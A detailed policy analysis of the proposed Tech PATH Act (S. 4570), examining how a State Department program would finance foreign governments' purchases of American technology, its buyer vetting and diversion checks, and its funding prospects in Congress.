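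The bureau may have hired since then, but the department has had wider difficulty managing aid. In July 2026 its inspector general reviewed programs the department had taken over from the U.S. Agency for International Development. State Department OIG's *Evaluation of Department of State Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs* (2026) identified problems with staffing, training, computer access and incomplete data. A technology program would also need enough trained staff, working computer access and complete data.

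The office would have a director, a deputy and any other staff the Secretary thought appropriate. The committee version requires commercial experience, and people who have it would be hard to recruit because they can earn much more in industry. The committee dropped a special hiring power that would have helped, since it also let the Secretary set the pay of those employees, up to a limit on the pay scale for senior political appointees.

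The bill would authorize $2 million to set up the office over fiscal years 2026 through 2028, the first of which has already ended. If the $2 million covers the whole period, as the wording suggests, it would pay for only a handful of people. The Secretary could add staff from elsewhere in the department, but the office might still depend heavily on contractors and the industry experts.

### Forms of financial help

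The program's money could go to "assistance or financing," terms the bill doesn't define. In foreign aid, assistance usually means something the recipient doesn't repay, such as a grant, equipment or training. Financing presumably covers loans and guarantees. The bill never uses the word "subsidy," and the sponsors' summary, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, uses the phrase "financial incentives." The word "subsidize" in the Reuters report is fair, since a grant toward a purchase is a subsidy, but the bill doesn't guarantee any buyer a discount.

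The existing law on the CDT Fund, which would hold the program's money, is just as flexible. It lets the Secretary help foreign governments "on such terms and conditions as the Secretary may determine," as reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Title 22, §2349cc–1*. One buyer could therefore get a grant covering half the price, another a small loan, and a third only advice. The bill's references to managing grants and to "future grant decisions" suggest that its drafters expected grants to be the main form of help.

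The money could go to civilian agencies. Police and military agencies could receive it only if they own and operate civilian critical infrastructure, such as an air force that runs civilian air traffic control. This restriction would probably rule out help with a police camera network like the one Huawei sold to Uganda.

The bill also requires the department to develop "blended finance," in which public money makes a project safe enough for private investors to join. Suppose a new subsea cable costs $100 million. The program could put in $10 million and agree to bear the first $10 million of any losses, and banks might then lend the other $90 million on terms that the cable's owner could afford. This stretches public money a long way when a project earns income, as a cable does from the telephone and internet companies that use it. It works less well for a ministry's software, which brings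 in no income to repay investors. (The bill says blended finance should advance the program's "objections," an evident slip for "objectives" that survived the committee's rewrite.)

Partner governments would normally pay part of the cost. The Secretary would have to seek cost-sharing "to the maximum extent practicable," on the theory that a government that has spent its own money will maintain what it bought and buy more. The bill sets no minimum share, so the program could pay the whole cost for a very poor country.

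The program is also meant to identify suitable financing from other parts of the American government, such as a study paid for by the Trade and Development Agency or an investment by the Development Finance Corporation. Loans from those agencies would come out of their own budgets. The Export-Import Bank would often be the best fit, but the committee has dropped it from the agencies named in the bill, so an office with few finance specialists might overlook it.

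### Deployment, training and the eight-year limit

After the purchase, the program would help install the technology and pass on the knowledge needed to run it. Under the introduced text, the department would have designed and implemented "plans" for procurement and deployment. The committee version drops the word "plans," which read literally means the department would carry out the procurement itself. The edit was probably meant only to tighten the wording, because the foreign government is the buyer in the rest of the bill, and nothing in it authorizes the department to buy technology and resell it, as the Pentagon does with many weapons.

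Training would cover how to define requirements, run a purchase, configure equipment and integrate American products with a government's existing systems. Integration could be the hardest of these, because many of the governments the program mainly targets already have Chinese networks, and an American system would have to work alongside them for years.

In a release from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the sponsors call for "long-term training and maintenance support," but section 4 does not list maintenance among the services the program would provide. The department could pay for it as part of "assistance," or a buyer could include it in its contract. A ministry comparing offers would still want a written commitment to maintenance, since a Chinese supplier may promise to send engineers whenever something breaks.

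The department would have to notify the foreign affairs and appropriations committees of both chambers at least 15 days before committing money from the CDT Fund. The committees could object, but the notice requirement alone wouldn't let them stop a payment. The annual report would go to the foreign affairs committees and, under the committee version, to the two committees that oversee commerce. It would describe the next steps planned for each partner government and any difficulties with its participation. GAO would review the program, including whether the department had enough staff, within a year and at least every two years after that. It would probably have few purchases to examine in its first review.

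If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, the program would run for eight years, until the end of 2034, although the bill authorizes money only through September 2031. Eight years is long enough to plan and lay a subsea cable, but a government that joined in the seventh year would get little of the long-term support the bill describes. A ministry's contracts with its suppliers would continue after the program ended, but any grant toward its cloud subscription would stop, so the department is supposed to help buyers plan their own budgets beyond that point.

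### A hypothetical purchase: the health ministry

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry wants five years of cloud computing and an AI model that summarizes patients' records. A Chinese company offers the package for $30 million, and an American company offers a similar one for $40 million. The ministry could receive the program's money because it is a civilian agency, and the Chinese offer would help draw attention to its case.

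A grant is the simplest way to close the $10 million gap. The ministry would pay $30 million and the program $10 million, which would also satisfy the bill's preference for cost-sharing. The full $500 million would support 50 such purchases if the department spent it on nothing else.

A low-interest loan could achieve much of the same result at a lower cost. Suppose the ministry would otherwise have to borrow at 9 percent a year, and an American agency lends it the $40 million at 3 percent, with equal yearly payments over five years.

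| Offer and interest rate | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| Chinese offer, $30 million at 9 percent | $7.7 million |
| American offer, $40 million at 9 percent | $10.3 million |
| American offer, $40 million at 3 percent | $8.7 million |
| Chinese offer, $30 million at 3 percent | $6.6 million |

The cheap loan cuts the yearly difference from $2.6 million to $1.0 million. In today's money, the loan is worth about $6 million to the ministry, so a grant of $4 million would cover the rest of the difference. If the American government can borrow at 4 percent and the ministry repays, the loan costs the government only about $1.1 million in lost interest. But the ministry might not repay, which is why lenders charge it 9 percent. The loan loses most of its advantage if a Chinese bank also offers 3 percent, as the last row of the table shows. Chinese suppliers have often brought cheap loans with them,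 so the office should expect this.

The program could also take some items out of the American price. If the $40 million includes $3 million for training staff and moving old records, the department could provide those services itself and reduce the gap to $7 million. The ministry would save money, but American taxpayers would pay for the work. A feasibility study might reduce the total cost by finding that the ministry needs less computing power than either company proposed, though a smaller system would probably lower the Chinese price too.

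An allied supplier might offer the package for $35 million. The program could support that purchase under the bill's definition of trusted technology, and the price gap would be halved without using public money. The ministry would avoid a Chinese supplier, but the American company would lose the sale.

Other provisions wouldn't change the $40 million price. Help with export licenses could bring the system into use sooner, and a technology expert at the embassy could answer the ministry's questions. The department also couldn't order the American company to match the Chinese price, because section 8 bars it from making its support conditional on terms that American companies "would not voluntarily accept" in an ordinary commercial deal. The company could choose to cut its price to win the contract, and might do so if another American company were bidding.

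After five years, the ministry would also face another price difference of about $2 million a year, because cloud computing is a service it has to keep paying for. The sustainability assessment is supposed to determine in advance whether the ministry could cover this. Often it might not be able to, since a ministry that could easily afford the American price would not have needed a grant. The office would then have to turn away a buyer that the program exists to win over, or approve the purchase and hope that American prices fall. That hope is reasonable for the AI model, at least, because model prices have been falling fast.

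The Chinese company could learn of the grant and cut its offer to $25 million. The office would then have to decide whether to add another $5 million, and the bill contains no rule for when to stop. The ministry could also exaggerate or invent the Chinese offer to get a larger grant. A sensible office would ask to see the offer in writing and set a limit on its own contribution before negotiations began.

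The bill's purchasing provisions do not prohibit the ministry from running a free Chinese model on the American cloud service. To prevent this, the department would have to put a condition in its agreement with the ministry and then check that the ministry complies.

### Who gets the benefit

One objection is that the program would subsidize some of the richest companies in the world. The ministry in the example would receive the $10 million grant but pass it on to its cloud supplier, probably a large American company that can already afford to compete abroad. If the company would have accepted $35 million to win the contract, half of the grant would go to keeping its price up.

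Section 8 opposes "state-directed" economic models and forbids the department to "unduly interfere with" competition among American providers, so the department shouldn't pick one American cloud company and send every ministry to it. But the bill doesn't require competitive bidding, which would be the most direct way to lower prices. Its ban on imposing commercial terms protects companies from officials who might demand a discount in return for access to subsidized customers. Foreign governments would be asked to share the program's costs, but the companies making the sales would not.

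The ban has a good purpose, since companies might stay out of a program that could dictate their prices or choose their business partners. It should not stop the department from asking for several bids, because bidding is voluntary. The office could ask for them on its own initiative, and should, at least for products like cloud computing that several American companies sell.

Section 8 also lets the Secretary give special help to small businesses and to companies without the connections to compete abroad. This could include introductions to foreign officials and guidance on how government purchasing works. The Secretary doesn't have to offer this help, and the bill reserves no share of the money for it. The help also must not give a small company an "unfair competitive advantage" over other American providers. The bill doesn't explain what would count as unfair, so a cautious official might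 do little beyond making introductions.

Large companies would probably win most of the big contracts under any rules, because few small ones can run a national cloud service. If the aim is to keep a ministry from depending on Huawei, a sale by a large American company serves it as well as a sale by a small one. The objection is strongest when the ministry would have bought American anyway, because the grant then only changes who pays. The bill doesn't require the office to show that its money made a difference. Congress could at least see from the annual report if two or three companies were taking most of the business.

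Under Section 8, foreign governments could also keep buying directly from American companies without the program's approval, though export controls and other laws would still apply. This would often be quicker for a government that can afford the American price and knows what it wants.

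## The conditions on buyers: security checks and human rights

A government that buys through the program would have to accept checks that it could avoid by buying directly from an American company. Section 4(e) of the Senate bill is mainly meant to prevent diversion, in which exported technology or remote access to it passes to someone not allowed to have it. Section 4(i) is mainly meant to stop governments from using the technology to repress their own people. The committee tightened section 4(e) and left section 4(i) unchanged.

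### Checks before approval

Before approving a partnership, the Secretary of State would have to assess how well the foreign government enforces export controls and how much countries of concern have invested in its critical sectors. The assessment would also cover the government's record of passing technology to those countries, including through remote access. The Secretary would have to coordinate with the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, and set monitoring requirements in proportion to the risk.

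Every agreement would have to provide for end-use monitoring, meaning checks after a sale that the buyer uses and keeps the technology as agreed. The bill doesn't define the term, set a number of inspections or specify a penalty for failing one. One agreement could require engineers to count servers twice a year, while another could require only a signed letter from a ministry. Officials could model the checks on those for exported weapons, but the bill doesn't require it.

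Under the introduced text, the assessment could have stayed inside the executive branch. The committee version requires it to go to four congressional committees and to be updated every year, including any improvements. Congress could then see whether a buyer's record was getting worse while the program kept paying. But the bill still sets no level of risk at which the Secretary must refuse, so a government that did badly on every test could still join, with closer monitoring.

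The investment test also conflicts with the program's choice of customers. Officials are supposed to approach governments at risk of adopting Chinese technology, and many of those governments already have Chinese money in their ports, power grids or telephone networks. Senegal, which has a national data center built with Huawei equipment and a Chinese loan, would be an obvious candidate for the program but also a clear risk. It would be sensible to respond to Chinese investment with more monitoring and only rarely with refusal. The bill allows this but doesn't require it.

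### Who could not take part

The bill attaches very different consequences to different findings about a buyer.

| Finding | Consequence under the committee version |
|---|---|
| It is a country of concern, under Treasury sanctions or on the Entity List | No program money |
| It is a police or military agency | No program money unless it owns and operates civilian critical infrastructure |
| The Secretary determines that it engages in the listed misuses of technology | No support of any kind |
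| It has committed serious human rights abuses or engaged in corruption | None stated |
| It has weak export controls, a record of passing on technology or heavy Chinese investment | Monitoring in proportion to the risk |

The bill takes its definition of a country of concern from a law that stops the Pentagon from buying certain magnets, tungsten and tantalum from North Korea, China, Russia and Iran. Other federal lists are longer, such as the one in a Justice Department rule on Americans' sensitive data, which adds Cuba and Venezuela. An official assessing a buyer's record under the bill would have to count technology passed to Russia but not technology passed to Venezuela.

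The sanctions bar covers "any country, entity, or person" under Treasury sanctions. This is clear enough for Cuba. It is less clear for the many countries where the Treasury has sanctioned particular officials or companies but not the state. On the most natural reading, only those officials and companies would lose access to the money. (The bill also places the Entity List in title 14 of the federal regulations, which covers aviation, instead of title 15. Since it names the list, the slip should do no harm.)

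The limit on police and military buyers is useful but leaves gaps. It depends on which agency receives the money, but a civilian agency can share a database or a cloud account with the police. In many countries the domestic intelligence service is a civilian body with no power of arrest, so it might qualify as a "civilian" agency, as might a telecoms regulator that orders internet shutdowns. The human rights vetting would be the main safeguard against abuse by such buyers.

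### A finding of abuse need not bar a buyer

The Secretary would have to check for "credible information" that a government has committed serious human rights abuses or engaged in corruption. The vetting must also cover whether the government uses, or is likely to use, technology supported by the program for any of these purposes:

- violating human rights
- surveillance that breaks rule-of-law principles or fundamental freedoms
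- monitoring journalists, activists, opposition parties or dissidents
- shutting down the internet, or limiting or controlling elections or protests
- political censorship, or targeting political opponents
- denying people technology or services because of race, religion, sex or similar factors
- transnational repression, such as threatening critics who live abroad

Only this list leads to disqualification. If the Secretary finds that a government's army has massacred civilians, or that its ministers have stolen public money, that paragraph of the bill requires no further action. The Secretary has wide discretion over partnerships and could either turn the government down or note the finding and approve the sale.

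There may be a case for this, since a country with a brutal army still has hospitals, and a better records system may do its people good. But corruption bears directly on a program that would give grants for government contracts, so it is odd that the bill states no consequence for a finding of corruption, not even extra auditing.

The wording of the disqualification is also unclear, and a Secretary could defend either a narrow or a broad reading. It applies to a government that the Secretary determines "to engage in" the listed activities, while the vetting also covers governments that are merely "likely" to misuse the program's technology. Because a first-time buyer doesn't have any of that technology yet, the narrow reading would bar a government only after it had received American help and abused it. The broad reading would exclude every government that censors its critics or spies on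 journalists by any means, probably including many that the program is mainly meant to win over.

Once the Secretary makes the determination, the bar can't be waived, and the bill describes no way to regain eligibility. This strictness could backfire, because a Secretary who wants to keep a strategically useful partner has a good reason never to make the determination, and the bill sets no deadline for it. The human rights vetting also lacks the yearly update that the committee added for diversion, and its results don't have to go to Congress. A government that had an acceptable record when it joined but began jailing journalists in its third year might not be reviewed again.

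### Whether other laws fill the gap

The bill relies on section 1 of Executive Order 13818 to define abuse and corruption. President Trump signed the order in December 2017 to carry out the Global Magnitsky Act. It lets the Treasury freeze the American property of foreigners responsible for serious human rights abuse and of officials involved in corruption, such as bribery or the theft of state assets. But section 1 doesn't define "serious human rights abuse," so the State Department would have to supply its own definition.

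The order could still bar a buyer indirectly. If the Treasury used it to sanction an official or agency, the Tech PATH Act would cut that official or agency off from the program's money. But sanctions on a minister don't automatically extend to the ministry, and the Treasury might never impose any.

The bill also cites section 620M of the Foreign Assistance Act, known as the Leahy law. *Global Human Rights* (2025), a short guide from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the law forbids assistance to a unit of a foreign security force if the Secretary of State has credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. In practice, officials look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting with official authority. The information only has to be reliable enough to base a decision on, which is a low standard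 of proof. The foreign government can regain aid for the unit by taking effective steps to bring those responsible to justice.

The Leahy law applies to individual security force units, not whole governments. The Tech PATH Act requires the Secretary to determine whether a "foreign government partner" is ineligible under the Leahy law, but a health ministry never could be, because it isn't a security force. The Leahy law also doesn't require officials to withhold aid over corruption, and surveillance or censorship would not normally count as a gross violation of human rights.

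The Leahy law would probably apply directly to some purchases. It covers assistance under the Foreign Assistance Act, according to FindLaw's copy of the text, and the program's money would go to a fund created by that act. An air force unit that runs civilian air traffic control would therefore have to pass Leahy vetting before it could receive a grant, even if the new bill didn't require it. This would help screen the small group of military and police buyers, but neither the Leahy law nor the bill would bar a whole government over a finding of serious abuse.

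### Chips that went to China

A prosecution in New York is a good test of the bill's checks on diversion. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, over a scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to China. The servers were worth at least $2.5 billion, according to *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026). That is five times what the Tech PATH Act would authorize for its whole program.

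Prosecutors allege that the equipment went through a buyer in Southeast Asia and that some of it continued to China in unmarked boxes. According to the indictment, as described in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), inspectors saw nonworking dummy machines because the real ones had already left. The conspirators also allegedly swapped serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department inspection.

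A broker pleaded guilty in November, and a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. On December 8, prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the case. He was allegedly acting for Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The servers were allegedly for Megaspeed "and other customers" (Faisal, *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*, 2026).

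The bill would not have applied to this scheme, because the buyers were private companies and no government asked for help. But suppose a Southeast Asian government had bought the same servers through the program for a national data center. The assessment of that government's export controls should have identified a risk, since dealers were using the region as a transit route. That finding would have led to more monitoring, but the alleged scheme evaded monitoring. An inspector who counts boxes and reads stickers can't detect a good fake. The agreement would have to require something harder to fake, such as proof that the machines are switched on and doing the work the government bought them for.

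One advantage of a government purchase is that people may notice if the servers disappear, as doctors would if a hospital records system ran on them. Spare machines in a half-empty national data center are a bigger risk because nobody depends on them.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has proposed that advanced chips include a way to verify their location and that exporters report diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March, Roll Call reported in September 2026. Location checks would fit well into the program's agreements, but the chip industry opposes them. Section 8 of the Tech PATH Act also forbids the State Department from demanding commercial terms that American companies wouldn't freely accept, and a company could argue that location tracking is such a term. It is better seen as a security measure, and Congress could settle the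 question by adding a sentence to the bill that says so.

### Chips that stay where they are

A Chinese company can use American chips by renting time on servers in another country. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, described this in June as "simply renting what they can't buy," according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). An inspector would still find every machine in place, so monitoring would have to cover customer records and ownership as well as equipment.

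The Commerce Department acted on this in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows it will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance," which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

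The bill has no threshold, so officials would have to consider even small amounts of remote access in a buyer's history. They would need to judge that history carefully, because before November many people in Washington regarded renting out such access as a legal loophole. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable." A government that allowed its data centers to rent to Chinese customers in 2025 may reasonably have thought it was breaking no American law.

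The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Several of them are the kind of customer the Tech PATH Act is meant for. The requirement does not apply to chips going to American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. An Indonesian ministry could therefore rent computing from an American company's data center in Jakarta without a new chip license, but would need one to put the same chips in its own data center. Renting is safer from Washington's point of view, but a government seeking control over its own data, as Senegal's is, would want its own data center.

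### Cameras and elections in Uganda

Uganda is a fair test of the human rights checks because its police bought a foreign surveillance system, Huawei's camera network, and the government's conduct before and after the purchase is well known. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan security officials get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become the leading opposition politician. Huawei denied it. In November 2020 Wine's arrest set off protests in which dozens of people died, and the police said they had used the cameras to help find suspects. The government cut off the internet around the January 2021 election.

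The limit on police buyers would probably have ruled out help with the cameras, and applying it doesn't require anyone to predict what a government will do. But it would not have stopped the telecoms regulator, a civilian agency, from asking for new network equipment.

The vetting would then have mattered, and officials would have had enough information to reach the right conclusion. Uganda had already blocked social media during its 2016 election, so they could reasonably have expected another shutdown. But it is doubtful that they would have acted on this. The bill would have required them to assess the government's eligibility without dictating the result, and a Secretary of State could have found many reasons not to declare it ineligible. Uganda had thousands of troops in Somalia fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist group that the United States was also fighting.

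End-use monitoring would have had trouble detecting this abuse too. The cameras stayed in Kampala, and the police used them to identify people, as agreed in the contract. Monitors could have found the abuse only by seeing whom the police were searching for. Few governments would give American officials that access, and granting it would also create a privacy problem.

### Whether strict conditions lose sales

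The argument against strict conditions is that each one makes the American offer slower and more intrusive, until the buyer chooses Huawei instead. Chinese suppliers don't usually ask customers about their export controls or their treatment of journalists. A yearly report to Congress on a friendly government's failings could also embarrass that government at home.

Industry groups made a version of this argument against the Cotton bill in September. According to Roll Call, they told congressional leaders that even the appearance of tighter federal control does damage, because it feeds the belief that foreign buyers can't trust American products. The groups' members include Nvidia, which has sales to protect, but the concern has some basis. American allies joined the industry in objecting to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing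 for advanced chips. *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* reports their argument that the rule could weaken competitiveness. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule.

The argument for the conditions is that careless sales would defeat the bill's purpose. If the program paid for servers that ended up in Shenzhen, American taxpayers would be subsidizing Chinese AI. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, commits the United States to both promoting "the global adoption of American technology" and preventing uses that threaten national security.

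Strict conditions are likely to lose more sales for some products than for others. China has had few advanced AI chips to spare, so a government that dislikes American inspections has had few other suppliers. Strict diversion checks on chips should therefore lose few sales, and they protect the technology that China most wants. China can supply its own firewalls, broadband equipment and office software, so diversion of these products matters little, and a buyer who finds the American process tiresome can easily buy elsewhere. The bill lets the Secretary adjust monitoring to the risk, but it requires the full assessment for every partnership, even one that only involves firewalls. A short form for low-risk products would save time without giving China anything useful.

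Human rights conditions are harder to judge by their effect on sales, since they are meant to block some sales. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of the Leahy laws see them as a way to distance the United States from abusive forces and to encourage better behavior. Encouragement works poorly when the buyer can go to another supplier. Refusing to finance Uganda's police would not have stopped them from buying cameras, but it would have kept American money out of the search for Bobi Wine's supporters.

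## What the $500 million is and whether Congress will provide it

The State Department can't promise a ministry a grant under the Tech PATH Act until Congress passes the bill and appropriates money for it. The bill would authorize a total of $500 million for the program over fiscal years 2026 through 2031, plus $2 million to set up its office. The first of those six years ended on September 30, 2026.

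### Whose budget it would come from

The committee version adds a section 11, which requires that money for the bill "shall be derived from" amounts authorized for the State Department or otherwise available to it. Sponsors often add clauses like this to reassure colleagues who oppose new spending, but this one still allows new money. The CDT Fund belongs to the State Department, so Congress could satisfy the clause either with a new appropriation to that fund or by shifting money from the department's other programs.

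The second outcome is more likely. Each appropriations bill has a spending ceiling, so an extra dollar for technology purchases usually means a dollar less for something else in the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its State Department bill for fiscal 2027 on November 16. Its chair, Susan Collins of Maine, said the bill would continue security aid to Taiwan and Ukraine, counter China's influence and provide $4.6 billion more for global health than the president had requested. That additional health money is about nine times what the Tech PATH Act would authorize over six years. A technology program could fit under countering China, but Collins didn't mention one in her statement.

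Appropriators could act before S. 4570 passes, because the CDT Fund already exists and its terms are flexible. If Congress put $80 million into the fund with an instruction to support purchases of American technology, the department could start a small version of the program at once. That version would lack the bill's eight-year duration, yearly reports and checks on buyers unless Congress wrote them into the appropriation.

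Even if Congress appropriates the money, it might not be spent. In July 2025 Congress canceled about $8 billion in foreign aid that it had already provided, at President Trump's request. The next month the administration asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion, so late in the fiscal year that the money could expire before Congress acted. The administration wants to export AI, so it has less reason to cancel funding for a technology program. But the authorization would last more than two and a half years after a new president takes office in January 2029.

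### Earlier State Department technology funds

Congress created the CDT Fund in December 2023, in State Department legislation attached to that year's defense bill. The fund is mainly meant to help other countries defend their networks and build digital systems they can trust. Such aid has usually been modest. In 2023, before the fund existed, the United States pledged $25 million to Costa Rica, where a ransomware attack had crippled government services the year before. The Tech PATH Act's $83 million a year could pay for about three efforts of that size.

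A closer precedent is the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund. Congress created it in the CHIPS Act of 2022, a law better known for subsidizing chip factories in the United States. The State Department was to use the money to promote secure telecommunications networks and strengthen semiconductor supply chains with friendly countries. The fund also received $500 million, at $100 million a year for fiscal years 2023 through 2027.

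The CHIPS Act appropriated its $500 million directly, so the State Department could plan five years of work without asking Congress for the money each year. But the Tech PATH program would have to compete for funding annually. The last CHIPS installment belongs to the current fiscal year, so any Tech PATH money would arrive as the earlier fund runs out and could replace it instead of adding to it.

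The CHIPS fund's semiconductor projects have tended to provide advice and training. In 2023, the department announced a $13.8 million agreement with Arizona State University to help countries in Latin America and the Indo-Pacific assemble, test and package chips. It also supported reviews of partner countries' chip industries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. Such work takes years to affect what a country's factories produce, and it is poor evidence on whether a grant can keep a contract from going to Huawei. Still, the department has had $100 million a year for related purposes since late 2022, and in 2026 the bill's sponsors thought that partner governments were increasingly turning to China, though the fund may have slowed that trend.

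The department would also have to spend the new money through a cyber bureau that the 2025 reorganization split and shrank. The bill would give the new office $2 million over three fiscal years. If the $500 million were spread evenly, the program would receive $250 million in those years, so the office's budget would be less than 1 percent of the money it managed. An office that small might spend slowly or favor a few large grants, since a $20 million grant takes little more paperwork than a $2 million one.

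### Eight purchases a year

Spread evenly over six fiscal years, $500 million comes to about $83 million a year. That would cover a $10 million price gap, like the one in the health ministry example, on eight purchases a year.

If Congress made up for missing 2026 by providing the full $500 million over the five remaining years, the program would have $100 million a year, enough for ten purchases. If Congress provided only $83 million a year, the total would fall to about $417 million. The same money would also pay for feasibility studies, training and monitoring. If they took a quarter of the $83 million, the program could close the gap on six purchases a year instead of eight.

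The $10 million gap is only an illustration. A ministry buying firewalls might need $1 million, while a subsea cable could take a whole year's budget. Federal agencies generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated, so the office couldn't sign a large grant in its first year and count on later budgets to cover it.

The $500 million could support a larger amount in loans, because federal budget law requires Congress to provide in advance only for a loan's expected lifetime cost, which is much less than the amount lent. That cost includes the interest the government gives up by lending at low rates and the payments it expects never to receive.

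In the health ministry example, the cheap $40 million loan costs the government about $1.1 million in lost interest, and the ministry still needs a $4 million grant. If the ministry were certain to repay, the purchase would cost the program $5.1 million. The saving shrinks as the expected losses from missed payments grow:

| Expected loss on the $40 million loan | Total cost per purchase | Purchases a year from $83 million |
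|---|---|---|
| None | $5.1 million | 16 |
| $2 million | $7.1 million | 11 |
| $4 million | $9.1 million | 9 |
| $4.9 million | $10.0 million | 8 |

If the government expects to lose $4.9 million on defaults, the loan costs it as much as the simple $10 million grant. A bank's 9 percent interest rate implies roughly the same loss, if the whole gap between that rate and the government's 4 percent borrowing rate covers the risk of default. If the bank has judged the risk correctly, lending saves the government nothing on average compared with the grant, and the government pays part of the subsidy later, when some borrowers default.

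The true number is probably between eight and 16 purchases a year. A bank's interest rate includes profit as well as expected losses, and a foreign government may be more reluctant to default on Washington than on a bank. The program could reach 20 purchases a year if it paid only the $4 million grants and the Development Finance Corporation (DFC) made the loans from its own budget. Taxpayers would still bear the cost of those loans, but it wouldn't count against the $500 million.

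### Whether the sum is too small

The $500 million is what the U.S. government would contribute, while the $213 billion Belt and Road figure is the value of deals, so comparing the two makes the program look smaller than it is. It would be fairer to count the full value of the purchases the program supports. Eight $40 million purchases a year total $320 million, almost four times the program's yearly spending. The most useful comparison would be with what China spends to make its digital exports cheaper, including the cost of its soft loans.

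Even after this correction, the objection that the sum is too small still holds. Dozens of countries are weighing Chinese technology against American technology, and each makes many purchases. Supporting eight purchases a year would leave out most of them. If the program put all its money into just four countries, each would get about $21 million a year. That could transform the government networks of a small Pacific island state, but it would make little difference in Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people.

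The program doesn't have to pay for everything itself. In December 2025, Congress raised the ceiling on the DFC's total investments and guarantees to $205 billion, about 400 times what the Tech PATH Act would authorize. Much of that capacity will go to mines, power plants and other non-digital projects, but if the new office steered even 1 percent of it toward digital projects, that would be about $2 billion, four times the office's own money. The office's most valuable employees might then be those who know how to prepare a ministry's project for a lender.

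This reply works better for a data center that charges its customers than for a tax agency's software licenses. For purchases that earn no income, the program would depend mostly on its own grants, and $83 million a year would run out quickly. The sum is reasonable for a trial in a handful of smaller countries but too small to counter Chinese technology worldwide.

A bigger budget wouldn't necessarily be better at the start. The department has no track record of running a program like this, and a few dozen purchases would show whether grants change what governments buy. But Congress could decide the trial is enough and never fund the larger program.

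### Through the committee without debate

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the bill on June 17 without discussing it. According to the committee's transcript, the chairman, Jim Risch, invited senators to speak about the 22 bills that the committee would pass together. They spoke about Syria, Tanzania, foreign lobbying and geothermal energy, then tried to work out which list of bills they were voting on, because some of their copies had 15 items and others had 24. The only mention of the bill before the voice vote came when Risch read out all the numbers, including "Number 2 is S. 4570." Pete Ricketts, the bill's Republican sponsor, spoke briefly, but only to thank a colleague.

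Nobody answered "nay," though Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee asked to be recorded as a no on two of the other bills. The lack of opposition is encouraging for the sponsors, but it also means that the public record contains no argument among senators about the size of the fund, the terms of its loans or how to compete with free Chinese models. Senators may have settled such questions in private, since the committee had already rewritten the bill by then.

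The leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee seem to value the bill. The committee's list of measures it passed that day has 24 entries, and the Tech PATH Act is one of three that Risch and Jeanne Shaheen named in their joint statement.

Getting a bill out of this committee has been much easier than getting it through the Senate. Shaheen told the meeting that the committee had passed 50 bills since the previous year, and said, "It would be nice if we could get some of them on the floor." The Senate can pass an uncontroversial bill in minutes if no senator objects. If one does, the majority leader can be forced to use days of floor time on the bill, which leaders rarely do for a program of this size.

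Risch reported the bill to the full Senate on July 27, the latest action in the Senate's bill record. There has been no sign since then of a floor vote or a companion bill in the House. The House could take up the Senate's bill without a companion, but a companion would give the proposal a House sponsor to argue for it.

The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates the cost of a bill that a committee has reported. An estimate for S. 4570 would depend mainly on how fast the State Department could spend the money. It would also assume that Congress appropriates what the bill authorizes, so a foreign ministry couldn't use the estimate to predict how much help it would get.

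### The year-end package

The Tech PATH Act needs to be attached to other legislation to become law. State Department bills often pass as part of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The regional technology officers' program became law that way in 2022, followed by the CDT Fund in 2023 and the DFC's higher ceiling in 2025. At the June meeting, Shaheen said she hoped that a bill repealing sanctions on Syria would "get added to other legislation that is moving."

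Shaheen is well placed to arrange one because she is a senior member of the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's defense bill. *Shaheen Secures Key National Security and New Hampshire Wins in Annual Defense Bill*, from her office, lists the provisions she won in the committee's version, and the Tech PATH Act isn't among them. Its absence is weak evidence about the final law, because the Armed Services Committee finished its version before the Foreign Relations Committee approved S. 4570, and negotiators commonly add other committees' bills later.

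This year's defense bill has had unusual trouble getting through Congress. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reported in July that Democrats had stopped it from moving forward in the Senate. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported that the House passed its own version that month by only 216 to 212. These difficulties were unrelated to AI exports, but they also affect the Tech PATH Act because it depends on the defense bill.

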